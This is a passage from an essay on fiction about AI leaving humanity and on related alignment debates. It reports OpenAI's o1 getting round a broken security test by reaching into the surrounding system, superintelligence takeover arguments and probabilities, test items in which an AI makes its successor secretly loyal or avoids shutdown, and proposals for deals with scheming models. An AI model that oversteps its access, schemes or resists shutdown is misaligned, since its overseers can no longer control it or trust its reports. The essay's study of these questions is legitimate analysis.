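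Goldstein suggests giving machines physical territory, among other ways of making them more like us. This differs from the usual argument for partition, which is about air and water. Distance alone didn't keep the peace between Rucker's boppers and the humans, but a border would at least let both sides see when somebody had crossed it. The top of Jupiter's atmosphere works well as a border because everyone knows where it is, but it holds only until the fast folk think they can cross it safely.

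He also proposes letting machines take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. A vote lets its holder exercise power without killing anyone, which is more or less the idea MacLeod took from Heinlein. Voting also lets both sides keep bargaining as circumstances change. But minds that can copy themselves could soon outnumber everyone else, and humans would then depend on a permanent majority to respect their rights. Current proposals for deals with AI systems face the same shift in power.

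Goldstein limits his claims to machines about as strong as humans. He writes that the model does not apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses less by fighting as the gap widens. In the illustration, this would mean a second period in which humans have no chance of winning and machines lose nothing by fighting. The machines would then not need to offer humans anything. Most of the minds in these stories are, or will soon be, that far ahead, so people can rely only on the machines not wanting what humans have, or caring about humans at least a little.

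### Earth's share of the Sun

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks superintelligences will want what humans have. His essay *The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight* (2024) argues against the view that they will leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty for everyone.

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Machines that built collectors all around the Sun could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that much. Yudkowsky compares this with the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who was worth about $170 billion at the time. The same fraction of his fortune is $77.18. Arnault would never miss it, but he won't send it to anyone who asks, and being rich doesn't give him a reason to.

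Because space is so abundant, a superintelligence would lose little by sparing Earth, but that doesn't give it a reason to. If it can always use more energy, it will find a use for ours, even if only one of its goals has no natural limit. Yudkowsky also doubts that such a machine would be too easygoing to take it. He argues that companies train their systems to solve hard problems, and a system that is good at hard problems doesn't stop at the first obstacle. He cites a security test of OpenAI's model o1 in which the computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found another way into the surrounding system, started the target and got the answer.

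If he is right, the last row of the table is the realistic one, and machines that leave will come back for Earth or block its sunlight. Distance would delay this. Moravec's emigrants settle space and develop faster than the companies guarding Earth, so Earth's sunlight would eventually be among the last left unused.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make the argument again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They consider reasons a superintelligence might keep people alive, including usefulness, trade, and the kind of affection people have for pets, and reject each one. They also expect machines to start building on Earth, because they are already here. Enough factories and power plants would make the planet too hot for people, even if nobody decided to harm them. This is a serious problem for stories of departure, since a machine that wants to leave for good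 must first build what it needs to go, and the damage it does in the meantime depends on how much it cares and how quickly it wants to leave.

The argument is strongest against people who rely on the size of space alone. It is weaker as a prediction because it depends on the machine having no concern at all for humans, or caring about something that living humans don't satisfy.

### A very small amount of concern

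The AI researcher Paul Christiano had pressed this point in exchanges with Soares in 2023. He argued that keeping humanity alive would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that it would need to care only very slightly about the wishes of existing creatures, perhaps enough to spend a trillionth of those resources on them. People have such concerns and will pay a little to save an obscure frog. Machines that learn from human writing, and whose makers reward them for being considerate, might end up with a weak version of the same feeling.

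Earth receives about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output, so a machine willing to give up only a trillionth of its resources for humanity would not spare us that sunlight if the Sun were its only star. Sparing it would fall within that limit once the machine controlled about 450 stars like the Sun. It would have to decide about Earth long before then, but a patient machine could take its future resources into account.

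Soares and Yudkowsky object that a machine's slight concern would protect people only if it were concern for people as they are. A machine that cared faintly about something like people might satisfy that concern better with creatures it designed for the purpose, much as humans bred small dogs instead of leaving the wolves alone. Human history supports both sides, since people have protected many species at some expense and wiped out others that would have cost almost nothing to keep.

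Christiano still thought people were at risk. In *My Views on "Doom"* (2023), he gave a 22 per cent chance that AI systems would take over and an 11 per cent chance that most humans would die because of a takeover. So he expected most people to survive about half of such takeovers, which is much better than Yudkowsky expects. A machine that cared a little about people might also kill many of them if they were in its way while it took control, then look after the survivors very well.

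### Paying for the sunlight

Trade seems to give the stronger side a reason to keep the terms that doesn't depend on kindness. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain by trading even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on what it does comparatively well. On this reasoning, superintelligences would still have jobs for humans and might pay them in sunlight.

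Yudkowsky replies that Ricardo compared trade with no trade, and didn't consider what happens if the stronger country can take the other's land. The theory also doesn't guarantee that anyone's work will pay for their food. Horses could still pull things after the car was invented, but some were sent to the glue factory anyway. Yudkowsky writes that Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted one and couldn't buy it for less elsewhere. A machine running on the same sunlight could presumably do anything humans could do for a superintelligence, and do it more efficiently.

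This seems right about ordinary labour. Before the machines become so powerful, humans do have things to trade, such as electricity, legal freedom or help with leaving. But such a trade brings back the commitment problem, because the machines would have to keep giving something in return after they had stopped needing what humans offered.

David Matolcsi proposes a stranger trade in *You Can, in Fact, Bamboozle an Unaligned AI into Sparing Your Life* (2024), published a few days after Yudkowsky's essay. It works like this:

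1. In some possible futures, humans build superintelligences that share their values, and so control a great deal of energy.
2. Those humans run simulations of hostile superintelligences that believe they have just taken over the real Earth.
3. When a simulated machine spares its simulated humans, the real humans reward it with something it wants.
4. A hostile machine that really has taken over can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations, so it spares Earth in case there is a reward.

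The tiny fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, which Yudkowsky uses in his argument, now helps humanity. Suppose a machine thinks there is one chance in a million that it is being tested, and it values all energy equally. The reward for sparing Earth would then have to be a million times the value of Earth's sunlight, or about 0.05 per cent of the Sun's output. A civilisation that owned even one star could supply that.

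The proposal has some weaknesses. A superintelligence might be able to tell a simulation from the real world, or might not care about rewards in a world it can't see. Someone in another possible future might offer it more for the same sunlight. The proposal also depends on successful humans spending real energy on machines that would have killed them, for the sake of people in a future that didn't happen. Their only reason to do this would be that they had said they would, and no machine could make them.

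## What the stories reveal about hopes and fears

Fearon's commitment problem and Yudkowsky's calculations about sunlight both make a peaceful parting look unlikely, yet writers kept imagining one. They may have been poor forecasters, but they may also have been writing about what they hoped for or feared, whether or not it was likely.

### Four hopes and their matching fears

In a 2019 article for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study ideas about intelligent machines at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works. As Baker (2024) explains in *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*, they identified four hopes, each with a parallel fear. Control links each hope to its fear. For example, an army of obedient machines is a hope for whoever commands it but becomes a fear once it stops obeying.

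The definitions below come from *Scary Robots*, a later paper by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal that tests the scheme on the public. The last column applies the scheme to machines that leave.

| Hope | Parallel fear | What happens when the machines go |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: machines keep people alive and healthy | Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | Both mostly go too, though a few people may follow, like Angie in *Mona Lisa Overdrive* |
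| Ease: machines do the drudgery | Obsolescence: machines put people out of work | The work comes back, unless the machines leave simpler software to do it, as Hamilton's SI does |
| Gratification: machines meet every desire | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another | Theodore loses Samantha and goes to see a friend |
| Dominance: machines give people power over others | Uprising: machines turn that power on their owners | Golem won't fight for the Pentagon or against it |

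The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* describes the same hopes and fears, but these come from Cave and Dihal, so the report doesn't confirm them independently. It also reports that a researcher at one of the workshops behind it had analysed more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, recurs in films about artificial intelligence.

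### The fear of being dull

In a lecture on these extremes, Dihal argues that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes also give it the autonomy to choose not to. Such a machine could rise up or leave, but the four pairs of hopes and fears include only the uprising.

Of the paired hopes and fears, separation is closest to the pair about dominance, because once the machine leaves, people can't use it against their enemies and it doesn't rule them. Nobody needs to control a machine that has gone, so the question of control, which links hope to fear in the other stories, more or less disappears, and the remaining hope is for peace and quiet.

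This hope seems to have been fairly new. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) reviews a hundred and fifty years of ideas about evolving machines. The most prominent theme in the early works it covers is the fear that machines will displace humanity as the dominant intelligent species. Several of these works also feature self-reproducing machines that help people explore and colonise other planets. By the 1980s, however, Rucker's boppers were living on the Moon for their own benefit.

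Separation also brings the fear of being left behind as uninteresting, which the four pairs don't plainly name. Obsolescence is similar, but there other people prefer the machine to you, as when an employer gives it your job or a friend would rather talk to it. Here the machine itself has met you and lost interest, which a government can't make up for with a pension.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a survey of serious writing on superintelligence, also concerns machines that don't care about people. It concludes that the danger comes from indifference, not malevolence, and points to how little humans have cared about the welfare of less intelligent species. But an indifferent machine has to stay, or at least come back, to do that kind of harm, so one that really leaves mostly hurts people's pride.

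Even hurt pride is rarer in these stories than one might expect. Lem's public forgets about Golem, and only the people who had worked with it feel the loss. In *Her*, Theodore feels it. *Helen A'Loy and other tales of female automata*, a response to Cave and Dihal, offers a gendered reading of the hopes and fears they describe, and *Her* shows why such a reading is useful. Samantha has a woman's voice and exists to keep a customer company, so when she leaves Theodore, she is also leaving a job she did not choose.

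### Machines too clever to write about

Writers might also send machines away because they don't know what else to do with them. This explanation is worth considering before the more interesting ones, because if it were sufficient, readers could infer nothing about anyone's hopes from a departure.

Vinge knew the problem as a novelist and described it in an essay best known as "The Coming Technological Singularity". The argument of Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, runs roughly as follows:

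1. Technology will probably produce minds greater than human ones within thirty years. (He would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.)
2. Those minds will set off the intelligence explosion that Good described.
3. The models that people use to think about the future will then stop working.
4. Writers who try to work out in detail what technology may do will therefore come to a point beyond which they can't see.

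In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), Vernor Vinge describes the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "an opaque wall across the future" for writers of hard science fiction, the kind that tries to respect the science. They had once been able to place it millions of years away, but he thought it was now close enough to spoil even a story about an empire of a few planets.

In a 2012 lecture, Vinge said that stories set after the singularity are hard to write because ordinary humans couldn't understand much of what the most important characters did. He came nearer there than in the essay to claiming that writers can't depict a mind greater than their own.

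Vinge's essay distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a different and greater kind of mind. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of doggy living. A writer can fake weak superhumanity by working slowly, as Lem could spend a month on a speech that Golem composes in seconds. But more time won't help a writer create a strongly superhuman character, because the writer is then in the dog's position.

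If writers send the machines away for convenience, the machines should leave soon after they surpass people, go somewhere nobody can observe, and leave behind a world that readers still recognise. *Neuromancer* fits this pattern. Gibson gives the merged mind a few lines on a hotel screen and returns to Case, whose world changes so little that Gibson could set two more novels in it. Vinge's own solution, in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, published a year before his essay on the singularity, is more elaborate. He divides the galaxy into zones, which keep the Powers in a region where their intelligence is unrestricted and limit intelligence elsewhere enough to make a plot possible.

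Vernor Vinge argued that writers can't realistically portray minds far smarter than their own, so making such a machine silent may simply be convenient. Lem's Golem doesn't fit that explanation, because it talks for most of the book before going quiet. Honest Annie does, since she is cleverer than Golem and never speaks to anyone. In Banks's *Excession*, the Minds exchange messages for page after page, and Vinge might reasonably have objected that they sound like very witty people.

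Some departures serve storytelling needs unrelated to machine intelligence. The nanites of "Evolution" have to leave the *Enterprise* partly because the next episode is set on the same ship. Dihal similarly calls Asimov's laws a storytelling device in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*.

Convenience can't be the whole explanation, because a writer has many ways to dispose of an awkward character. The machine can die, break into pieces, or turn out to be less clever than everyone thought. Butler had people ban machines altogether. None of these requires the machine to leave alive and on tolerable terms. The best evidence of an author's hopes and fears is therefore in the details the plot didn't need, such as who had wronged whom and whether anyone says goodbye.

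### Slaves and colonies

A writer who feels guilty about slavery would probably give the machines a history of forced labour and side with them when they leave. A writer who feels guilty about empire would probably portray the machines as a people who want to govern themselves, and the humans as a ruling power with no right to stop them. In both cases the humans would probably owe the machines something.

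Allen's *Caliban* trilogy fits the pattern closely. Its New Law robots work on their island, and smugglers help the runaways among them. Most of this resembles the history of American slavery.

*A Fire Upon the Deep* doesn't fit, since nobody has ever owned the Powers. The Culture's Minds have never been slaves either. *Hyperion* deals with empire, but its machines are among the colonisers.

Vinge shows little sign of guilt. In his text for the original symposium, reprinted as *The Singularity* (1993), he calls Asimov's robots a wonderful dream and asks the reader to imagine a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner. It could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. His concern for lesser beings seems to come from the prospect of becoming one. He passes on I. J. Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which is to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors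 to treat you, and adds that most of his friends don't believe in it because it is so hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

Guilt also doesn't easily explain why the machines leave instead of revolting. The Royal Society's report traces the idea of the machine as a servant back to the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has intelligent attendants made of gold, and Čapek made forced labour the motive for a massacre. Something else must have suggested a parting that both sides survive. It may have been decolonisation, because by the mid-1970s most of Europe's colonies had become independent and the former colonial powers still existed. This is a guess based on the dates, and it fits machines that secede better than machines that vanish altogether.

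### Gods that go away

If a religious reading of these stories is right, we should expect the machines to have power that people can't understand, a higher place to go, and believers who are sorry to see them leave.

Earlier science fiction had plenty of machine gods, but they tended to stay with humanity. In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies that there is, and kills the man who reaches for the switch. The original *Star Trek* returned to the idea several times. In "The Return of the Archons" (1967), a computer called Landru has ruled a placid society for some six thousand years, and in "The Apple" (1967), a machine called Vaal controls the weather for villagers who feed and worship it. Captain Kirk argues Landru into destroying itself and has Vaal destroyed.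 In these episodes, people submit to great power almost automatically until an outsider frees them.

*Star Trek: The Motion Picture* (1979) tells a religious story of separation. It fits the prediction very well, except that the believer is the machine. A civilisation of machines has given an old space probe from Earth immense powers, and the probe returns to unite with its creator, removing any living things that get in its way. It has learned everything it can about this universe and needs to become something more. It finally merges with a human, and the new being leaves the universe.

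Geraci and Robinson argue in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, that engineers and entrepreneurs who promise immortal minds in machines are doing religious work, whatever they call it. Novelists who describe transcendence may be doing some of this work too. Vinge's fiction includes applied theologians, and his essay ends with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what a mind becomes once it is beyond our comprehension.

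In *Golem XIV*, the machine ascends but gains no believers, since the public soon loses interest. This may be realistic, because a god that has left the universe does nothing for anybody and would need skilled priests to keep its worshippers. Landru gives orders and Vaal sends rain, so their worshippers have daily reasons to think about them.

### Children who leave home

Moravec's forecast in *Mind Children*, his book about robots, resembles a family story in which the children do well and keep their parents in a comfortable retirement. Fiction written in that spirit should have makers who feel responsible for their machines, a home the machines outgrow, and a fond farewell.

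"Evolution" comes close to a story about children growing up and leaving home. The nanites outgrow the ship, help repair what they broke, and move to a home that the adults find for them, though the boy who started them off is still at school himself.

The worst misfit is *The Cassini Division*, whose fast folk really are humanity's descendants, and whose relatives drop comets on them.

The comparison with children has a weakness that isn't apparent in the nanite episode. A human child grows up to be roughly as clever as its parents and then stops, so they can still talk to each other. Vinge doubts that even a person's own identity would survive growth without limit. He argues that a mind that lived forever would have to keep growing or repeat itself like a loop of tape, and he asks what fellow-feeling it could have with the soul it started as. If people might lose all sympathy with their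 former selves, they can hardly rely on their machines to keep sympathy with them. Vinge still thinks the best outcome would be for humans to become their own successors, so that some knowledge of their origins would temper any injustice that followed.

### Rivals that agree to live apart

Most of these writers lived through the Cold War, when two powers with incompatible systems could each destroy the other but did not. Stories modelled on it should have a guarded border, some spying, and a peace that depends on fear. They should also become rarer after 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved.

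*The Cassini Division* has nearly everything on that list, and even an argument about whether to negotiate or strike first. But MacLeod published it in 1998, after the Cold War had ended. Writers could still draw on the Cold War by then, but the main novels of transcendence, by Vinge and Banks, also came out after 1991, so the dates don't support the Cold War explanation.

Aldiss wrote "Neanderthal Planet" when a nuclear war seemed quite possible, and he puts one in the story's past. No balance of power follows from it, because the machines have nothing to fear from the humans in their zoo. Lem, who lived in communist Poland, starts with an arms race but drops it when Golem finds the contest unworthy of its attention. His story expresses a hope of being rid of the Cold War rather than managing it.

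### How much a small set of stories can prove

Each of the five explanations fits some of the stories, but this is weak evidence because they are easy to apply after the fact. The probe in the *Star Trek* film supports the religious reading, but a machine that crosses the galaxy to find its maker could just as well be read as a lost child. A better test would check whether slavery, gods and guarded borders appear equally often in stories from the same years in which the machines stay or conquer. If they do, these themes explain why people write about machines, but not why the machines leave. *R.U.R.* and Landru suggest that at least slavery and gods would fail this test.

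The stories are few and were chosen because they include a departure, so they can't show how common the wish for one was. Cave and Dihal draw on a much broader base of 300 works, but their claims concern the English-speaking West. The scholarly collection *AI Narratives*, which Dihal co-edited, has the same scope, as Reviews in History notes. Lem is the only major author of separation stories here who wrote in a language other than English. His machine is among the least interested in people, and it would be rash to infer a Polish hope from it.

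The authors do not represent the public either. The anthropologist Beth Singler observes in the University of Cambridge article that young white men write most stories about AI, for readers like themselves. Lem, Gibson, Rucker, Simmons, Vinge, Allen, Banks and MacLeod are all men, though not all were young.

In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan objects to reading this kind of fiction literally. She thinks the fear of superintelligent machines is a displacement that lets people avoid responsibility for the environmental and social damage that a resource-hungry industry causes. Allen's novels could support her, since the planet in them is dying from neglect while everyone argues about robots. But the world of *Neuromancer* is polluted and the novel shows very little anxiety about it, and a theory of unconscious displacement can count that lack of anxiety as evidence too. Her warning is more useful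 against treating a plot as a prediction than for deciding what a particular story is about.

### What the public feared

Cave and colleagues surveyed an online panel of 1,078 people and weighted the answers to represent the population of the United Kingdom. The 85 per cent who had heard of artificial intelligence scored one statement for each hope and fear from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and then scored how likely it was to come true. In the table, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3, while "excited" and "likely" mean 8 to 10.

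| Statement | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Two of the supposed hopes worried more people than they excited: the perfect artificial friend and the smarter weapon that the Pentagon in Lem's fiction badly wanted.

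None of the statements mentions machines leaving, so the survey can't show whether anyone hoped for it or minded the idea that a computer might find them boring. It does give a rough idea of how respondents would have valued a departure. It would have removed their three greatest worries, which were obsolescence, alienation and uprising, but also ease, the most popular item and the one that most people expected to get. A secession like the TechnoCore's appeals to this mixture of feelings because people keep the services while the machines stay out of sight.

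Cave and colleagues admit that their wording of obsolescence and alienation overlaps, so the two scores of 51 per cent may partly measure the same worry. The survey also dates from 2019 at the latest, before most people had used a chatbot, so it is a poor guide to what Britons think in 2026.

The survey doesn't link the public's fears to novels either. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when they described artificial intelligence, and every title they gave was a film or a television series. *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* came up most often, with six mentions.

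The respondents and the novelists do agree, though, that a few people decide for everyone else. Almost 62 per cent of the panel disagreed that they could influence how artificial intelligence develops. When Cave and colleagues asked why, one respondent wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Some blamed companies or governments, and others thought nothing could stop the technology.

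## How people who build and study AI have used these stories

Some of the people who do influence how artificial intelligence develops have told the public which science fiction they admire, and the name that comes up most often is Iain M. Banks. The literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, collect statements by the heads of technology companies and argue that these men misread him. Their paper mixes what the executives said with what journalists and critics have said about them, so the table separates the two. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks.)

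| Person | What he said or did | What others attribute to him |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Called himself a "utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks"; recommended *Excession* and *The Player of Games*; named his family office Excession | Boucher and McAvan think he casts himself as a superior intellect beyond ordinary morality |
| Jeff Bezos, Amazon | Called Banks "a huge personal favourite" when discussing Amazon's attempt at a Culture television series | Nothing specific |
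| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list | Nothing specific |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the series "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future" | Nothing specific |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Wrote in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that "The Culture's values are a winning strategy" | Boucher and McAvan take him to mean that AI can cut short violence and speed up the spread of democracy |
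| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Boucher and McAvan quote nothing from him | Their abstract lists him among Banks's declared admirers, but in the paper it is commentators who link OpenAI's aims to the Culture |

Hassabis values the Culture as a picture of a universe in which humanity has built AI and lives alongside it, and the others seem to like the same thing. None of their statements is about a machine that leaves, and the author they chose writes about machines that could leave but mostly stay. But anyone who wants a society like the Culture has to give its Minds a reason to stay, and the novels are little help with this because the Culture's designers solved the problem thousands of years before the stories begin.

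Musk's choice of name for his family office is odder. He named it after the ancient object in *Excession*, a novel about the Culture, a society run by superintelligent machines called Minds. In Boucher and McAvan's account of the epilogue, the object decides that the Minds aren't ready to join a higher civilisation, and it withdraws.

Banks is also a strange favourite for billionaires, since he was a socialist who disliked the very rich. Boucher and McAvan's explanation is that technology companies expect AI to disrupt a great many people's work before it brings abundance, and that a famous novel about the abundance makes the disruption easier to justify.

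Boucher and McAvan focus mainly on Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, which deceives and sabotages societies the Culture disapproves of. In *The Player of Games*, the Minds manoeuvre a champion player into a contest that decides who rules an empire. By the end, the emperor is dead and his empire is in chaos. Boucher and McAvan think Banks wanted readers to feel uneasy about this. They argue that the executives miss the irony and conclude that clever people may manipulate everybody else for a good cause.

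This is persuasive as criticism of the novels. Banks gave the case against the Culture to Horza, the protagonist of *Consider Phlebas*, who tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines." The claim about the executives is much weaker. None of the statements that Boucher and McAvan quote mentions Special Circumstances, and Hassabis names *Consider Phlebas* among his favourites, so he has at least read Horza's objection. Their reading of Musk depends heavily on a company's name.

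They also make a more modest claim, that fiction gives these men a ready-made vision to point to rather than determining what they do. Amodei's essay fits that well, since he had an argument about values and used a novel to illustrate it.

### Why a story isn't evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected for a long time to starting from novels and films at all. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an entry on a discussion site that he helped to make popular, traces his name for the mistake to a talk he gave in 2003. In the essay version, Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people reply with *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. His argument goes roughly like this:

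1. Storytellers and forecasters have different aims. A film in which humanity suddenly dies out would be dull, even if that is likelier than heroes defeating an army of robots.
2. Allowing for this bias isn't enough, because a novelist must choose one course of events and fill in the details. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes and admit ignorance.
3. Readers give the whole bundle of details a short label, such as "The Matrix", and ask whether it will come true.
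4. That question skips the hardest part of the work, which is finding the possibilities that deserve attention in the first place.
5. The label also sets the terms of the debate. People who begin with a robot war ask who would win, and forget to ask what other kinds of mind somebody might build.
6. Even people who don't believe the story treat it as a precedent, as if the events had happened on some other planet.

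He illustrates the second step with a parody of a novel nobody would read, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, a crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

For the fourth step he treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a claim that takes 100 bits of information to specify, which makes it one of about 10<sup>30</sup> possibilities. Evidence worth 98 bits would narrow these to four. Nearly all the work is therefore in narrowing the possibilities enough that it makes sense to ask whether *The Matrix* will come true, and someone who starts with the film hasn't done any of that work.

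Yudkowsky caught himself treating a Vinge novel as evidence. Someone had argued that connecting brains to computers wouldn't raise intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in *Marooned in Realtime*, didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that Tunç was fictional and that Vinge had simply chosen to write him that way.

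He allows that such a decision carries a little weight, since an author may be making a sincere forecast. In that case, it's better to consider the forecast directly. Vinge's 1993 essay and Moravec's plans for robots in space make claims that a reader can dispute without mentioning a character.

Yudkowsky's argument applies to stories about machines leaving as much as to stories about war. Asking whether the machines will leave, like Golem, or stay, like the Minds, is a bad question because it considers only two possibilities that writers found interesting. It's less clear that the executives commit the fallacy. Hassabis can call the Culture the best picture of a future with AI and mean only that he would like to live there. He would commit the fallacy if he argued that real superintelligences will be kind because Banks's are.

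### What a story can do instead

Wei Dai replied on the same site with *Fictional Evidence vs Fictional Insight* (2010). He agrees that fiction provides little evidence but argues that it can provide insight, by which he mostly means a hypothesis that the reader had never considered and that deserves more than a negligible probability. People need insight because they can't think of everything, whereas a perfect reasoner with unlimited time would already have considered every hypothesis.

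His example is *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which he credits with several ideas that have greatly influenced his life. He took from it things to consider, not a prediction that superintelligences will settle at the edge of the galaxy. One reader rejected the fifth idea on his list, arguing that even the best computer security in the world wouldn't stop a superintelligence.

Another reader objected that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis. Analysts ask what could happen, while storytellers ask what would make an entertaining plot, and the reader thought this explained the difference between *Terminator* and the paperclip maximiser (an imagined machine that destroys the world because its only goal is to make paperclips). The person he was answering pointed out that anyone who had waited for the serious studies would never have heard of many of these ideas, but then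 largely conceded.

Lem's *Golem XIV* vividly depicted a machine leaving humanity decades before companies had anything like it to worry about. Whether a real machine would do the same depends on questions about values and resources that no one can answer from the novel.

*Learning from counterfactuals* (2020), also posted on the site, describes a use that Dai's account leaves out. Its author learned from fiction by reacting to it, and still draws on those feelings about disasters that never happened when making decisions. A viewer who has felt Theodore's loss in *Her* knows something about how it might feel to lose an artificial companion, but this is knowledge about the viewer and doesn't help predict what the companion would do.

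### Stories as training data

Stories about AI might also influence AI systems themselves, whether or not people believe the stories. Companies train language models on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and some of it describes how AI systems behave. A model that has learned to associate AIs with deception might deceive people when told that it is an AI. In a 2025 essay, Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a system acts against its makers' intentions.

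Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The models had the same design and differed mainly in what they read about AI:

- The baseline model read ordinary text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
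- The filtered model read text from which a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI, including villains such as the computer HAL 9000. The filter flagged about 9 per cent of the main training data.
- The third model read ordinary text plus made-up documents in which AIs misbehave, amounting to about 1 per cent of its data.
- The fourth read ordinary text plus the same proportion of documents in which AIs behave well.

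The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The misaligned action usually gets the AI something useful, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that question from a passage in *AI 2027*, a forecast told as a story, so the test also drew on a kind of fiction.

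The researchers had generated training documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, which were based on articles. They had generated none for the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks, so they could check whether the models had learned anything more general. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column shows the results after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

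| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Little or nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about good AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the extra documents hadn't covered. Bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over to the textbook questions. After further training, the model trained on the bad examples even behaved better than the baseline. Perhaps bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad documents only near the end of the initial training, the harm lasted, and the finished models chose the misaligned action 42 or 43 per cent of the time.

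### Did they test fiction?

The tests used some fiction, but no stories about machines leaving humanity. The extra documents mixed science fiction passages and film summaries with research papers, news articles and lectures, so the main results can't show what the fiction contributed. The filter doesn't isolate the effect of fiction either, because it removed factual writing about AI along with the novels.

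A separate experiment used only stories, in two sets. The first consisted of 5,219 pieces of old fiction with a helpful AI added, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast artificial companion. The second consisted of 28,872 stories about a virtuous being named with a special symbol, so that the researchers could later tell the model that it was that being. Both sets were much less effective than the documents about good AIs in the main experiment.

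Tice and colleagues suggest several reasons. Most of the words in a story describe scenery, plot and other characters. Unlike the documents in the main experiment, the stories mostly didn't closely resemble the test. A model this small may also be unable to apply a story about a kind companion on a raft to a decision about its own successor. In one hopeful result, a model told it was the virtuous being did better than the baseline. But it had also learned from filtered text, which improves the score even without stories, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stories helped.

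Neither set was about machines that leave humanity. Huck's companion is nearly the opposite, an AI whose chief virtue is that it stays. The test would also be poor at detecting a good departure, because it offers an aligned action and a misaligned one, and avoiding shutdown or guarding one's own goals usually counts as misaligned. Golem would probably do badly on it, although it starts no wars and spends years giving lectures.

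Each set of extra documents in the main training came to about five billion tokens, while a dozen novels come to perhaps two million. If the separation stories influence real models at all, they probably do so through the much larger quantity of discussion about them, but nobody in these experiments measured that.

The study has other limits, most of which its authors point out. Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world. The models are far less capable than the best current ones, and each training run took so much computing time (about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip) that the researchers couldn't repeat it to see how much the results varied by chance. The additional training on good examples also lowered the models' scores on general tests of ability by between 2 and 4 percentage points. It also didn't prevent a known problem in which a model trained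 on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving worse in general.

Still, the work has already produced a new use for fiction. In some of their training, the researchers used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs that were intended for machines to read. They thank a group called Hyperstition for collecting the stories.

### Offers to machines that can't leave

People have begun to propose real bargains with AI systems, and a few resemble the terms in the novels. In *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider a machine that secretly wants something its makers don't, but is too weak to be confident of taking it. Such a machine might do better to admit this, or to work honestly on making later systems safe, in return for compensation, such as a share of resources to use later for its own purposes.

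This is basically a treaty, since each side gives something up and gets something back. It also reverses the commitment problem, because for now the humans are the stronger side and the machine has to trust them. It has little reason to, since it can't sue, and companies routinely test their models with invented situations, so an offer of payment could easily be another test. Lukas Finnveden suggests in *Being honest with AIs* (2025) that a company could reserve one clearly marked kind of message in which it never lies. That would help only if the company had kept to the rule for long enough and the model had some way of knowing this.

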